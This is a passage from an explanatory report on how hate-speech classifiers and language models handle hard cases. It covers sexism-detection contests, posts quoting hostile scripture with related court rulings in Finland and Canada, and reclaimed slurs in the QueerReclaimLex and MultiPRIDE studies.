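Chiril and colleagues' paper also includes an example of a reported tweet, in which a woman describes waking on the underground to find a stranger's hand on her leg. The tweet contains no hostile words.

In the contest's basic yes-or-no task, all three kinds of tweet count as sexist. The winning system's F1 score of 0.82 therefore doesn't show how well it would work for moderation, since a perfect system would flag the woman harassed on the underground as well as her harassers. The intention task is closer to what a moderator needs. It uses 10,034 English and Spanish tweets, 2,076 of them for testing, and a system has to label each tweet with one of the three intentions or as "not sexist".

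The best of the 138 entries in 2025 had a macro-F1 of 0.57, while labelling every tweet "not sexist" would have scored 0.16. The winners, Tian, Trippas and Rizoiu (2025, *Mario at EXIST 2025*), fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, by training an add-on for each task that amounts to under 2% of the model's parameters. On the contest's own measure, their system scored 0.59 in Spanish and 0.37 in English. They suggest that the gap comes from differences in the training data, in how people express sexism in the two languages, or both.

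General-purpose language models had no clear advantage. One team tried both a small fine-tuned classifier and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 and placed no higher than 30th, although its macro-F1 of 0.53 was not far behind the winner's. Another team compared a fine-tuned model with two language models given no training examples, and the fine-tuned model did best on most measures.

A score of 0.57 may exaggerate the trouble such a system would cause on a platform. If the niece had written "My uncle announced at dinner that women can't drive. I was ashamed of him", her post would both report sexism and condemn it. A system that picked a different one of those labels from the contest's would lose marks, but a moderator would leave the post up either way. The contest's scoring also ranks errors differently from how a moderator would. It penalizes confusing "not sexist" with "reported" more than confusing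 "direct" with "reported", though the first mistake involves only posts that should stay up and the second can leave an attack online or take down a victim's account of one. The published rankings give only overall scores, so they don't show how often the systems took a report for an attack.

The 2026 edition of EXIST covers only memes and videos, according to *Why EXIST?* from UNED, the Spanish distance-learning university that helps to run the contest. The only intention labels for memes are "direct" and "judgemental", so there is no longer a category for testimony. Six people labelled each of the 3,984 training memes, but they agreed much less about intention than Chiril and colleagues' trained students did. *Human-Centered Multimodal Fusion for Sexism Detection in Memes* (2026) reports a kappa of about 0.19, compared with 0.71 for the students. For 835 of the memes, no label received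 enough votes to count.

*BioSentinel at EXIST 2026* (Munisamy, Raguveer and Kuila, 2026) describes an entry that processed only the words in each meme. It came 49th of 187, with a macro-F1 of 0.42, so its results are weak evidence of what the best systems can do. In the team's own trials before the final test, its F1 score for judgemental memes was 0.07. One meme it misclassified describes a family meal at which the father gets the biggest piece of fish and the mother the smallest. Most annotators took this as criticism, but the system labelled it "not sexist", a mistake that would not harm the person who posted it. The paper also describes the judgemental category as implicit or ironic sexism, which is nearly the opposite of the organisers' definition. If the team could misunderstand the category, some of the annotators may have done so too.

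### Newer models

GPT-4's results with the combined prompt suggest that it could handle counterspeech well when the writer objected clearly and the prompt explained the difference between use and mention. Language models have improved a great deal since GPT-4 came out in 2023, so today's best models should be able to match that on the same kind of text.

Large language models may still flag too much when the text is less tidy. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so even though the instructions made some allowance for quotation. Their errors also include wrongly flagged jokes and mild language, so they can't be compared directly with GPT-4's 8.9%.

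## What makes hostile passages from scripture a separate difficulty?

People who write counterspeech reject the hostile words they repeat, but people who post scripture usually believe the text. A churchgoer who posts Leviticus 18:22 may well accept the verse as God's law, which would make them one of its principals in Goffman's sense. If endorsing hostile words were enough to make a post hateful, this post would be hateful.

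But a person can believe a verse without attacking the people it seems to condemn. One Christian may hold that Leviticus is the word of God and that its rules bound only ancient Israel. Another may think it still forbids sex between men, and bear no ill will towards gay neighbours. A third may enjoy using it to insult them. All three would say the text is true, so a moderator has to work out what each writer is doing with the verse, and to whom.

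Four invented posts could all contain Leviticus 18:22:

- A parish account that posts a chapter of the Bible every day reaches Leviticus 18.
- A student of Hebrew asks whether "abomination" is a good translation.
- A man who has left his church adds, "They read me this when I was fifteen."
- A stranger posts the verse under the photograph of the two grooms.

Only the stranger is attacking anyone. The student and the former churchgoer have added words that a classifier could use, but the stranger may have posted exactly the same text as the parish.

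People also quote scripture without quotation marks or cite only the chapter and verse. Leviticus 20:13 prescribes death for men who have sex with men. Someone who posts only "Leviticus 20:13" under a photograph of a gay couple may be making a threat, but a classifier can't recognize it without connecting the reference to what the verse says.

Believers can also turn biblical names into insults. *Thou Shalt Not Take the Lord's Name in Vain* (Lopes-Silva, Botelho-Francisco and colleagues, 2022) describes a Brazilian Facebook page that in 2019 invited its followers to post "gospel" curses, so that they could be angry without sinning. Expressions such as "Amalekite" and "Belial's daughter" let religious people call someone wicked or impure without using a word that a slur filter would recognise. A content moderator in a book by Sarah Roberts, which the paper cites, found that moderators needed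 to read the Bible to understand some of the abuse.

### A Bible post and a pamphlet in Finland

Judges can read a whole pamphlet, hear from its writer and spend months on one post, and still disagree. Päivi Räsänen, a Finnish member of parliament and former interior minister, faced charges over two texts about homosexuality. Finnish law punishes anyone who publishes a message that threatens, defames or insults a group because of a characteristic such as sexual orientation. A district court and an appeal court dismissed all the charges, but on 26 March 2026 the Supreme Court of Finland acquitted her over one text and convicted her over the other (*KKO:2026:27*, 2026).

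The acquittal concerned a social media post from 2019. The Evangelical Lutheran Church of Finland had announced its support for Helsinki Pride, and Räsänen, who sat on one of its parish councils, asked how that fitted with the Bible. She attached an image of verses that treat same-sex sexual acts negatively. Prosecutors said she had insulted gay people by calling homosexuality shameful and a sin.

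The judges assessed her words and the verses as a single text, and noted that she had taken "shame" and "sin" from the verses. They concluded that she was criticising the Church's leaders and joining a debate about how to interpret the Bible. They held that there should be a high threshold for criminal law to intervene in arguments over a religious community's scripture. In that context, her post did not insult gay people in the legal sense. Ertuğrul Kaan Yıldırım, a doctoral researcher, reports in the University of Turku's *Beyond Räsänen* that the judges were unanimous on this charge.

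The conviction concerned a pamphlet Räsänen wrote in 2004 for a Lutheran foundation. Prosecutors charged her over its availability online from 2019, not over the print edition. In it she called homosexuality a disorder of psychosexual development and a sexual deviation. Three of the five judges found these claims insulting, though not every passage the prosecutors had cited. They accepted that she was contributing to a public debate, but reasoned that the claims were incorrect, that anyone could read them online, and that readers might give extra weight to a member of parliament with medical training. The other two judges thought it unnecessary to restrict her freedom of expression and religion.

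Räsänen and the foundation's manager each had to pay 20 unit fines, and the foundation a corporate fine of €5,000. The Supreme Court of Finland also ordered them to take the unlawful passages down.

Laura Restuccia's commentary in Law and Pluralism's *Finnish Supreme Court, 2026:27, 26 March 2026* stresses that the offensive passages made medical and social claims and did not concern doctrine or sacred texts. Räsänen's acquittal doesn't support a rule that clears scripture and examines only what the writer adds, because the judges also relied on whom she was addressing and what dispute she was joining. Someone who posted the same verses under a photograph of two grooms could not rely on either point.

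The judges didn't give religious context a fixed weight either. In the post it counted in her favour, because the argument was about what the Bible requires of the Church. In the pamphlet, they thought the strongly religious context could increase the harm. A classifier that treated religious language as a sign of innocence, or of guilt, would get one of the two texts wrong. A text-only classifier would also have missed the verses in the image.

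### An advertisement made of references

A Canadian case concerned an advertisement with hardly any words. Hugh Owens of Regina placed it in Saskatoon's newspaper, the *StarPhoenix*, on 30 June 1997. According to The Alabama Baptist's *Canadian court rules in favor of religious freedom*, it listed verses from Romans, Leviticus and 1 Corinthians, followed by an equals sign and two stick men holding hands. A circle with a slash covered the men.

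Three gay activists complained. The Saskatchewan Human Rights Commission ordered Owens and the newspaper each to pay every complainant 1,500 Canadian dollars, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, an American law blog. A judge upheld the ruling against Owens in 2002, but the province's Court of Appeal unanimously overturned it in April 2006.

Justice Robert Richards reasoned that an objective reader would know the passages came from a larger work, an argument Leishman (2006) quotes with approval in *Catholic Insight*. The Bible as a whole, Richards wrote, is a source of messages about "love, tolerance and forgiveness". He called the advertisement blunt and doubtless upsetting to many, but did not find it hateful. *Appeal court decision worries gay* (2006) reports that Gens Hellquist, one of the complainants, said he was very disappointed, and that gay activists feared the ruling would provoke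 violence.

Richards's argument works well for someone who posts a whole chapter, but less well for Owens, who chose a few passages, left out the ones about love and forgiveness, and used the crossed-out figures to add his own conclusion. The advertisement is also hard to classify because its hostile message came from combining scripture references with a drawing, so a classifier would have to look up the references and interpret the drawing.

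The Supreme Court of Canada returned to Saskatchewan's law in *Saskatchewan (H.R.C.) v. Whatcott* (2013), a case about four flyers that William Whatcott had distributed. The judges struck out the law's ban on ridiculing or belittling a group or affronting its dignity. They reasoned that a ban on hurting people's feelings gave too little weight to the search for truth and to open political debate. They kept the ban on exposing a group to hatred, which they understood as extreme detestation and vilification that risks leading to discrimination.

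All six judges found that two of the flyers, including one entitled "Sodomites in our Public Schools", were hate speech, according to Canadian Lawyer. The other two, which were identical, quoted a Bible passage that the judges did not consider hateful. Justice Marshall Rothstein wrote in the judgment that it would take "unusual circumstances and context" to turn a simple reading or publication of a holy text into hate speech. A moderator could likewise leave scripture up by default unless the setting turns it against someone. The verse under the wedding photograph seems a fair candidate for the exception, but a program that received only the verse would always leave it up.

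### Canada removes its religious defence

Until 2026, a Canadian charged with wilfully promoting hatred could argue in their defence that they had expressed a good-faith opinion on a religious subject or based on a religious text. The Parliament of Canada's *Bill C-9* (2026) repealed this defence and the matching defence to the offence of promoting antisemitism by condoning, denying or downplaying the Holocaust. The bill received royal assent on 18 June and took effect 30 days later.

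Supporters of the repeal argue that honest believers never needed the defence. The Senate of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2026), the record of a debate on 28 April, includes an opponent's summary of the position of Kristopher Wells, the bill's Senate sponsor. By this account, Wells thinks the threshold for hate speech is extremely high and good-faith teaching or debate does not reach it, because the offence requires a deliberate intention to promote hatred. Senator Donna Dasko also thought the bill protected defendants adequately, but wanted more clarity about the repeal.

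Defendants had invoked the religious defence only a handful of times, and never successfully. Courts had refused to let people use religious speech as a cover for deliberately promoting hatred, according to *Bill C-9 has passed* (2026) by the Evangelical Fellowship of Canada, which had campaigned to keep the defence.

Opponents argued from the same record that if the defence had never freed anyone who promoted hatred, removing it would gain little and believers would lose a clear assurance. In a speech that a colleague read out, Senator Yonah Martin said a House of Commons committee had made the change at the last minute without hearing witnesses. Martin added that the Supreme Court had relied on the statutory defences when it upheld the hate-speech law. The Canadian Council of Imams and the president of the Catholic bishops' conference both warned that believers would censor themselves.

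The disagreement turns on whether the defence did anything that the intent requirement didn't already do. The Fellowship thinks that it helped in borderline cases. Since nobody ever won with it, the evidence would have to come from charges that prosecutors decided not to bring or sermons that preachers didn't water down, and neither is easy to count. The Fellowship itself accepts that the repeal doesn't make reading or teaching scripture a crime. Several safeguards remain:

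- **Intent:** prosecutors must prove that the speaker wilfully promoted hatred, and the offence doesn't cover private conversation.
- **A high threshold:** the law now defines hatred as an intense and extreme emotion clearly associated with vilification and detestation. A statement doesn't promote hatred solely because it discredits, humiliates, hurts or offends.
- **Consent:** no prosecution can start without the Attorney General's consent.
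- **Other defences:** defendants can still argue that their statements were true, that they made them for the public benefit, or that they were pointing out hateful material so that someone could remove it.
- **Clarification:** the law doesn't prohibit religious and other statements on matters of public interest if the speaker doesn't wilfully promote hatred.

The Fellowship reasonably calls the clarification circular. A speaker who doesn't wilfully promote hatred hasn't committed the offence anyway, so the clause reassures people but protects no one who wasn't already protected.

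### Exempting quotations from religious texts

A simpler rule would exempt all quotations from scripture. The Australian government proposed something close to this in January 2026. The *Exposure Draft of the Combatting Antisemitism, Hate and Extremism Bill 2026* (Attorney-General's Department, 2026) would have created an offence of promoting racial hatred, punishable by up to five years in prison. People would have had a defence if they did nothing more than quote or refer to a religious text for religious teaching or discussion.

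Critics attacked the defence immediately. The Jerusalem Post pointed out that it would cover a preacher who recited a hadith, a report of the Prophet Muhammad's words, in which a stone tells a Muslim to kill the Jew hiding behind it. Gladman (2026), in *Religious beliefs should be no excuse for hate crimes, says RSA*, objected that the draft didn't define "religious text". Luke McNamara, a law professor, thought the defence might do more harm than good, according to the Law Society Journal's *Understanding the federal government's proposed hate speech laws*. The government had dropped the whole offence by the time parliament passed the legislation on 20 January, according to The Daily Declaration, a site that campaigned against the bill.

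The Australian draft would have been easier to automate than the Finnish judges' reasoning, because a program can check whether a text comes from the Bible or the Quran. But anyone who wants to threaten a group can look for a suitable verse. The draft tried to prevent this by requiring that the text be quoted for teaching or discussion, so a moderator would still have to judge the writer's intention.

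### Religious speech under Meta's rules

Meta allowed more religious discussion when it rewrote its hateful conduct policy in January 2025. The new policy let people call others mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation, and Meta cited political and religious discourse about transgender people and homosexuality as a reason. The policy also let people argue on religious grounds that gay people should not work in the military, the police or teaching.

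Meta's allowance for claims of abnormality applies equally to writers who don't quote scripture or aren't religious, so Meta doesn't have to judge whether someone's faith is sincere. It covers much the same claim as the one that led to Räsänen's conviction, so a post could comply with Meta's policy but break Finnish law. Yıldırım explains that under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a platform would generally have to remove such a post only in the country where it was illegal.

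Religious language can also look like a threat. In 2020 Meta removed a post from a Facebook group that seemed to be for Muslims in India. The post referred to taking a sword from its scabbard if people spoke against the Prophet, and mentioned President Emmanuel Macron of France. According to Meta's *Case on a veiled threat based on religious beliefs* (2023), the company itself referred the removal to the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews some of its removals. The Board overturned the decision in February 2021, and Meta restored the post.

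The Board also told Meta to publish its criteria for veiled threats, which it said should consider the writer's intent and identity, the audience and the wider context. Meta agreed to explain its criteria but said it did not directly use the writer's identity or the full audience when judging such posts, though outside partners who advised it might. The Finnish judges who convicted Räsänen relied on both her identity, as a member of parliament with medical training, and her audience, since anyone could read her pamphlet online.

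Some mistakes involve no hostile words. In June 2023, an Instagram user in Pakistan posted a photograph of themselves in bridal wear with the caption "alhamdulillah", meaning "praise be to God". Meta removed it under its rule against praising dangerous organisations and individuals, and restored it only after the user appealed to the Oversight Board. According to the Board's *Praise be to God*, Meta conceded that the post referred to no such organisation or person.

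The Board didn't say whether a person or a program had made the mistake, so the case is evidence about Meta's enforcement, not about any particular classifier. It noted that it had asked Meta to evaluate its automated enforcement of the rule and to publish error rates by region and language. Meta had declined both requests.

### Few direct tests on sacred texts

Published tests of classifiers on passages from the Bible, the Quran or other sacred books are scarce. One of the few results comes from *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024), a paper about removing harmful material from a collection of out-of-copyright books and newspapers before it is used to train language models. The researchers first tried an existing toxicity classifier, based on the language model RoBERTa, and read some of the texts it scored highest.

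A classifier flagged passages from the Bible as toxic. It gave a score of 0.99 out of 1 to a passage from Deuteronomy 14 that tells the Israelites not to eat animals that have died of natural causes, not to cook a young goat in its mother's milk, and to set aside a tenth of their harvest. This was plainly a false positive, since the passage insults nobody.

Arnett and colleagues suspect that the archaic English caused the high score, because the classifier had learned from modern web text. That is plausible, but the passage also contains the words "dieth", "alien" and "fear", and the researchers found elsewhere that the classifier gave too much weight to "fear" and "army". Scoring the same passage in a modern translation would help separate the two explanations. If the archaic style is the cause, quoting the King James Version, as the churchgoer did, carries a risk that quoting a newer translation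 doesn't. The researchers picked their examples from the highest scores, so the result doesn't show how often the classifier misjudges scripture.

They then trained a replacement on labels from a language model, Llama 3.1, using a scale from 0 to 3. A text that describes prejudice or violence objectively, without promoting it, should score 0, but Llama was very sensitive to any description of violence. The books in the collection also received the highest scores for religious bias. The researchers suggest this may be because books were more likely to have religious content. Some of those books may be sectarian, but others may have scored highly just for discussing religion.

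Newer systems can also wrongly flag text for describing violence. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that violence was the reason for 81.5% of the flags from OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a service that developers use to screen text. The endpoint flagged a biographical text because it described the car crash that killed Joe Biden's first wife and daughter. The researchers didn't test scripture, but a system that flags a description of a car crash could easily flag the story of Cain killing Abel.

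Large language models are better able to recognise a verse. In *Detecting Religious Language in Climate Discourse* (2025), GPT and Llama models identified a quoted sentence as Psalm 121:1. They also followed the researchers' instruction not to label sentences as religious if they only described a religious tradition. *Scripture Detector* (2026) describes a tool, built by William Mattingly of Yale University, that uses Google's Gemini models to find biblical references in longer texts.

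Recognising a verse doesn't tell a moderation model why someone quoted it. A model that always allowed Leviticus 18:22 would protect a stranger using the verse to harass someone as well as a parish quoting it in worship. If the model always flagged the verse, it would remove a student's question about the Hebrew. A famous psalm that attacks nobody is an easier case.

Tests are scarce even though researchers in language technology often use scripture. Hutchinson (2024), in *Modeling the Sacred*, found thousands of papers in the field's main archive that seem to use religious texts. The Bible is convenient for training translation systems because it is free, carefully translated into more than 2,000 languages and divided into numbered verses. Of 88 papers mentioning the Bible that Hutchinson examined, 23% concerned machine translation and 18% introduced a new dataset or word resource. The papers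 rarely mentioned that the Bible is a religious book. Its numbered verses and many translations would also make it easy to compare a classifier's scores for the same verse across versions and languages.

### Posts that only name a religion

Researchers have better measurements of a different mistake, in which a classifier flags a harmless comment because it names a religious group. For example, it might flag "I'm Muslim and I teach maths", which doesn't quote or condemn anything. If many of the training comments that mention Muslims are abusive, the classifier can learn to treat the word "Muslim" as a sign of abuse.

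Hasan's *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Toxicity Classification for Muslim Identity Contexts* (2026) used a large public set of labelled comments from Jigsaw to measure how often a baseline model wrongly flagged harmless content related to Muslims. The false positive rate was 2.73%, a tenfold disparity. That is about 27 of every 1,000 harmless comments, compared with about three at a rate ten times lower.

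Hasan then changed the weight of each comment in training. The rate fell to 0.15%, and the gap closed. An analysis of which words influenced the scores indicated that the model no longer linked religious identifiers with toxicity. This is a large improvement if the model still catches abuse of Muslims.

Stopping a model from reacting to the names of religions or groups may do little for scripture. Leviticus 18:22 contains no such name, so a model could stop reacting to the word "Muslim" and still react to "abomination". A model might also handle verses well and still penalise people for saying what they believe.

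Everyday religious expressions fall somewhere between the two. *Arabic Offensive Language on Twitter* (2020) examined 36 false positives from an older Arabic classifier. They included a tweet that quoted an insult and a colloquial saying that tells someone who doesn't fast in Ramadan that they have lost their faith. Taken literally, the saying is an accusation, but the researchers treated it as a harmless idiom.

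### A blocklist built from the Bible

Lopes-Silva and colleagues tried to detect religious hostility that ordinary filters miss, which is the opposite error. They collected 4,214,699 comments posted between 2013 and 2016 on the Facebook page of Marco Feliciano, a Brazilian pastor and congressman known for intolerant statements. They compared the nouns and adjectives in the comments with those in a Catholic Bible in Portuguese and found 9,505 words in both. They narrowed these to the 108 words that occurred 35, 36 or 37 times, using a method that looks for meaningful words in the middle of the frequency range.

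Two trained coders then read the 3,614 comments that contained those words, after reaching a kappa of 0.646. They found that commenters had used 25 of the words in hateful contexts, including "camels", "light", "drums", "donkeys", "tight" and "habitat". One comment told members of another faith to go and beat their drums, and another blamed homosexuality on growing up in a "female habitat".

The list would work very badly as a filter on its own. The coders' categories add up to only 40 hateful comments. The 25 words occurred about 36 times each, or roughly 900 times in all, so a program that removed every comment containing one of them would be wrong more than 95% of the time. Lopes-Silva and colleagues acknowledge that the words aren't hateful in isolation and that a system needs to consider the whole sentence. The method also selects words that have little to do with scripture, because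 a word needs to appear only once in the Bible to qualify. One of them is "tight", which commenters used to describe trousers.

The study doesn't show how often people used actual verses to attack others either. The coders excluded comments of more than 3,000 characters, because these were verbatim quotations from the Bible or text copied from elsewhere.

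## Can a classifier recognise a reclaimed slur, and does knowing the speaker help?

A moderator judging a Bible verse mainly needs to know how the poster is using it, but with a reclaimed slur, who the poster is matters as well. "Morning, f-words" is a greeting when a gay man writes it to his friends and an insult when a stranger writes it under their holiday photos. All four systems tested in HateCheck misjudged most reclaimed slurs, but its researchers had written the test sentences themselves. Later studies use real posts, and some also tell the models about who wrote each post.

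### Posts by gender-queer writers

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, built a dataset called QueerReclaimLex. "Gender-queer" is their umbrella term for people whose gender falls outside social norms, including transgender and non-binary people. They made the dataset in three steps:

1. They started with 3 million tweets by about 3,000 people whose Twitter profiles gave non-binary pronouns. From these they chose posts that used a slur without apparent contempt, but that Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, rated highly toxic.
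2. They replaced the slur in each post with a blank, which gave them 109 templates. In one, the writer longs for another [slur] at work.
3. They filled each blank with eight different words, including "queer", the f-word and a slur for transgender people (the t-word).

Versions of the same template differ by one word, so any difference in a model's scores must come from that word. The first step also made the test harder, because it chose posts that Detoxify had rated toxic. Detoxify was bound to do badly on these posts, and similar models probably did too. The error rates therefore apply to difficult posts rather than typical ones.

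Six gender-queer annotators, recruited through Queer in AI, judged whether posts were harmful, with two annotators for each post. They judged each post once assuming that the author belonged to the group the slur targets, and once assuming that the author was an outsider. They rated 15.5% of the posts harmful when they assumed an in-group author and 82.4% when they assumed an outsider.

Part of that gap comes from the instructions. The definition of harm listed nine acts that count only when an outsider commits them, such as using a slur pejoratively or stereotyping a minority. Only making someone reasonably fear injury and defending an oppressive system count whoever commits them. An annotator who followed the definition had to label most in-group posts as not harmful. This may also be why these annotators, with a kappa of 0.80 for in-group authors and 0.60 for outsiders, agreed much better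 than those in the IYKYK study.

In the remaining judgements, annotators were less likely to object to an outsider's use of a slur when it appeared in a quotation, a memory of abuse, counterspeech, or a discussion of the word or of identity. They objected to an in-group author's use mostly when the author applied the word to somebody else.

Dorn and colleagues then tested five models, all now old: Detoxify, Perspective API, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Mistral. On posts with a supposed in-group author, every model flagged far too much. The scores that Dorn and colleagues report are precision (P), the share of flagged posts that really were harmful, and recall (R), the share of harmful posts that the model flagged. If b is the share of all posts that are harmful, here 0.155, then the share of harmless posts that a model wrongly flagged is:

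False positive rate = R × [b ÷ (1 − b)] × [(1 − P) ÷ P]

GPT-3.5 had a precision of 0.18 and a recall of 0.97, which implies a false positive rate of about 81%. Its precision was barely better than the 0.155 it would have had by flagging every post.

### Telling a model who wrote the post

Dorn and colleagues gave the three language models three prompts. The plain prompt contained the definition of harm and the post. The second added a sentence stating whether an in-group or an out-group member had written the post. The third also included four worked examples with step-by-step explanations. In one example, an old woman refuses to pay for her coffee because a "transvestite" is serving her, and the explanation is that a trans person may recount being called a slur without doing harm.

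The table compares the plain prompt with the one that gave both identity and worked examples, for posts by in-group authors. The last column comes from the formula above, so its figures are approximate.

| Model and prompt | Precision | Recall | Harmless posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, plain | 0.18 | 0.97 | 81% |
| GPT-3.5, identity and examples | 0.31 | 0.90 | 37% |
| Llama 2, plain | 0.19 | 0.90 | 70% |
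| Llama 2, identity and examples | 0.40 | 0.78 | 21% |
| Mistral, plain | 0.24 | 0.65 | 38% |
| Mistral, identity and examples | 0.32 | 0.28 | 11% |

Mistral had the lowest rate of wrongful flags, at 11%, but it missed 72% of the harmful posts. Llama 2 improved most, cutting its wrongful flags by more than two-thirds while still catching 78% of the harmful posts.

Stating the author's identity without examples helped much less on in-group posts. Llama 2's precision stayed at about 0.18, and Mistral's F1 score did not change. The statement had more effect when it identified the author as an outsider. GPT-3.5 then caught 80% of the harmful posts instead of 64%, and Llama 2 caught 80% instead of 54%, though Mistral caught fewer. The statement therefore mainly made GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 stricter with outsiders, and they needed examples to become more lenient with members. But adding examples lowered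 GPT-3.5's recall on outsiders' posts from 80% to 53%.

The models did poorly partly because they reacted to particular words. With the plain prompt, which of the eight words a post contained explained at least 19% of the variation in each model's scores, compared with at most 5% of the variation in the annotators' judgements. The models' share fell as the prompt supplied more context.

Dorn and colleagues also looked at 464 posts whose text showed that the author was a member, for instance by writing "us". Precision on these posts was only 0.05 to 0.08 with the plain prompt, and they conclude that language models are particularly likely to misjudge them. But precision is bound to be low when so few posts are harmful. Every recall score here is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests that only about 15 of the 464 were. By the same arithmetic as before, GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged about 60%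 of the harmless posts among these, against 81% overall, and Llama 2 and Mistral also did somewhat better than on the full set. So the models did respond to signs of membership in the text, though far too weakly.

Chance and Chang audited somewhat newer systems, all from 2024. They compared the outputs of four moderation models and four general-purpose models with the majority verdicts of the IYKYK annotators. Across the three slurs, Cohen's kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, and for the n-word nearly every score was below zero. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post. Its developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, so this was outside its intended use, but platforms increasingly reuse such models.

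On that corpus, always answering "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that figure, and only with a longer prompt that defined reclaimed and derogatory use and told the model to assume that the author belonged to the community.

The annotators had also worked under that assumption, but the plain prompt never mentioned it. A model given that prompt could therefore disagree with the annotators simply because it read a post as an outsider's insult. The longer prompt removed this mismatch but helped only some of the models. It raised the F1 scores of GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation model and Gemma 2, and lowered those of Llama 3 and WildChat, where most of the labels that changed became wrong.

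### Training on reclaimed posts

Unlike prompting, fine-tuning changes what a model has learned. In *Hate Speech Detection and Reclaimed Language*, Zsisku, Zubiaga and Dubossarsky (2024) built the Reclaimed Hate Speech Dataset and used it to fine-tune a RoBERTa model already trained to detect hate speech. False positives fell significantly. The result is only useful if the model still catches attacks that use the same words.

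MultiPRIDE, a contest held in early 2026, tested whether systems could tell when a writer was using a word related to LGBTQ+ people in a reclaimed way. It was part of EVALITA, an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection of 4,983 posts in Italian, Spanish and English, written between 2020 and 2022, each containing such a word. The English posts come from the Reclaimed Hate Speech Dataset.

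The organisers recruited 165 native speakers and tried to balance them by gender and by whether they identified as LGBTQ+. Five people judged each post, and the majority decided its label. Nineteen teams took part. They received 60% of the posts for training, and the organisers kept the rest as a test set.

| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Labelled reclaimed | 346 (19%) | 221 (15%) | 147 (9%) |
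| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Best macro-F1 from the text alone | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Macro-F1 for always answering "not reclaimed" | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The last row shows how much of each score a program could get without doing anything. In English, 1,564 of the 1,711 posts are not reclaimed. A program that gave that answer every time would get them all right and the other 147 wrong:

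F1 for "not reclaimed" = 2 × 1,564 ÷ (2 × 1,564 + 147) ≈ 0.955

F1 for "reclaimed" = 0

Macro-F1 = (0.955 + 0) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.48

The best English score of 0.64 is thus much closer to doing nothing than it looks. The precision and recall of the winning systems translate into these counts on the test set:

| Best text-only system | Reclaimed posts found | Other posts wrongly called reclaimed |
|---|---|---|
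| Italian | 110 of 139 | 15 |
| Spanish | 52 of 88 | 28 |
| English | 22 of 59 | 45 |

The English winner was right about 88.0% of the posts. Always answering "not reclaimed" would have been right about 91.4% of them, although it would never identify a reclaimed slur. A single fixed answer can have high accuracy when it is correct for most posts, which is also why a rule flagging every slur can beat a classifier that detects stance.

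The English winner, built by a team called Avahi, used a graph of reclaimed terms to find likely ones in a post, then included them in a prompt to Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. Avahi's system came 22nd of 24 in Italian. In Spanish it found 80 of the 88 reclaimed posts, far more than the winner, but also labelled 116 other posts as reclaimed.

Systems that didn't rely on a large language model for the decision won every other text-only or biography task. Most of the 19 teams fine-tuned older kinds of classifier, and the organisers' own baseline, one such classifier per language, was hard to beat. Vázquez-Ramos, Mata-Vázquez and Pachón-Álvarez (2026) compared the two approaches in *I2C At MultiPRIDE*. Their fine-tuned language models scored 0.62 in Italian and 0.49 in each of the other two languages, while a multilingual classifier scored 0.84 in Italian and 0.71 and 0.57 in the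 others. The language models were small, one with only half a billion parameters, so the comparison gives little idea of how the largest current models would perform.

English was hardest partly because it had the fewest reclaimed posts in its training set, 88 compared with 207 in Italian. Bayrami Asl Tekanlou, Bakhtiyarzadeh and Razmara (2026), in *Challenger at MultiPRIDE*, tried to compensate by translating posts into other languages and back to create new examples, and by discarding posts whose labels looked wrong. They still found only 19 of the 59 reclaimed English posts.

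The English labels are also weak. The five annotators often disagreed (alpha 0.16), and one person's vote can decide a three-to-two majority. One post that the organisers print as an example of reclaimed use is a joke by someone who uses the t-word only for cars, as short for "transmission", and calls transgender people too fabulous for abbreviations. The joke is friendly, but the writer isn't reclaiming the slur. Kurrek and colleagues would probably have classed it as a homonym. A system that labelled the post "not reclaimed" would have been marked wrong for a reasonable reading.

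### What the systems may have learned instead

The second-best system for Italian, described in *MilaNLP at MultiPRIDE* (Crescenzi, Muti and Nozza, 2026), had almost no way of representing a speaker's stance. It counted the words, word pairs and short runs of letters in each post, giving more weight to those that appear in fewer posts. A logistic regression, which is a simple classifier, then learned how strongly each one predicted the label "reclaimed". The system scored 0.896, just behind the winner's 0.898. In the team's own trials, a fine-tuned Italian BERT did worse, and a small language model given only an instruction scored 0.17.

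Counting words worked because certain words nearly gave the answer away. Ferrando and colleagues counted how often each term appeared in reclaimed and other posts in the Italian test set:

| Term | In reclaimed posts | In other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Three forms of a playful respelling of the Italian f-word, with two letters swapped | 61 | 0 |
| Usual masculine spellings of the same word | 43 | 105 |
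| Feminine forms of the same word | 12 | 3 |
| "trans" | 5 | 451 |

The respelling is a useful clue because people who joke with the word invent new forms of it, but a program can use it without understanding reclamation. If no post contains more than one of the three forms, a rule that labels a post "reclaimed" whenever it contains one would catch 61 of the 139 reclaimed posts and produce no false positives. Its macro-F1 would be about 0.77, well above the best English score. The rule would also mislabel any hostile post that used the respelling.

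"Trans" is an ordinary adjective that almost nobody in the data was reclaiming. It appears in about three-quarters of the Italian posts labelled "not reclaimed", so a system can classify most of that category correctly from that one word. The English data has no comparable word. The f-word and its plural appear in 48 reclaimed posts and 422 others, so a system has to use the rest of the post to tell them apart.

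The way the organisers collected the posts also limits what the scores show. They searched first for LGBTQ+ terms and then for words that often accompany reclaimed uses, such as "pride", "rainbow" and "rights". Ferrando and colleagues warn that systems may pick up these surface cues instead of signs of the writer's intention. The search would have missed the greeting "Morning, f-words", which contains none of the second group of words. The contest has few casual uses between friends, which may be the ones that moderators most often misread.

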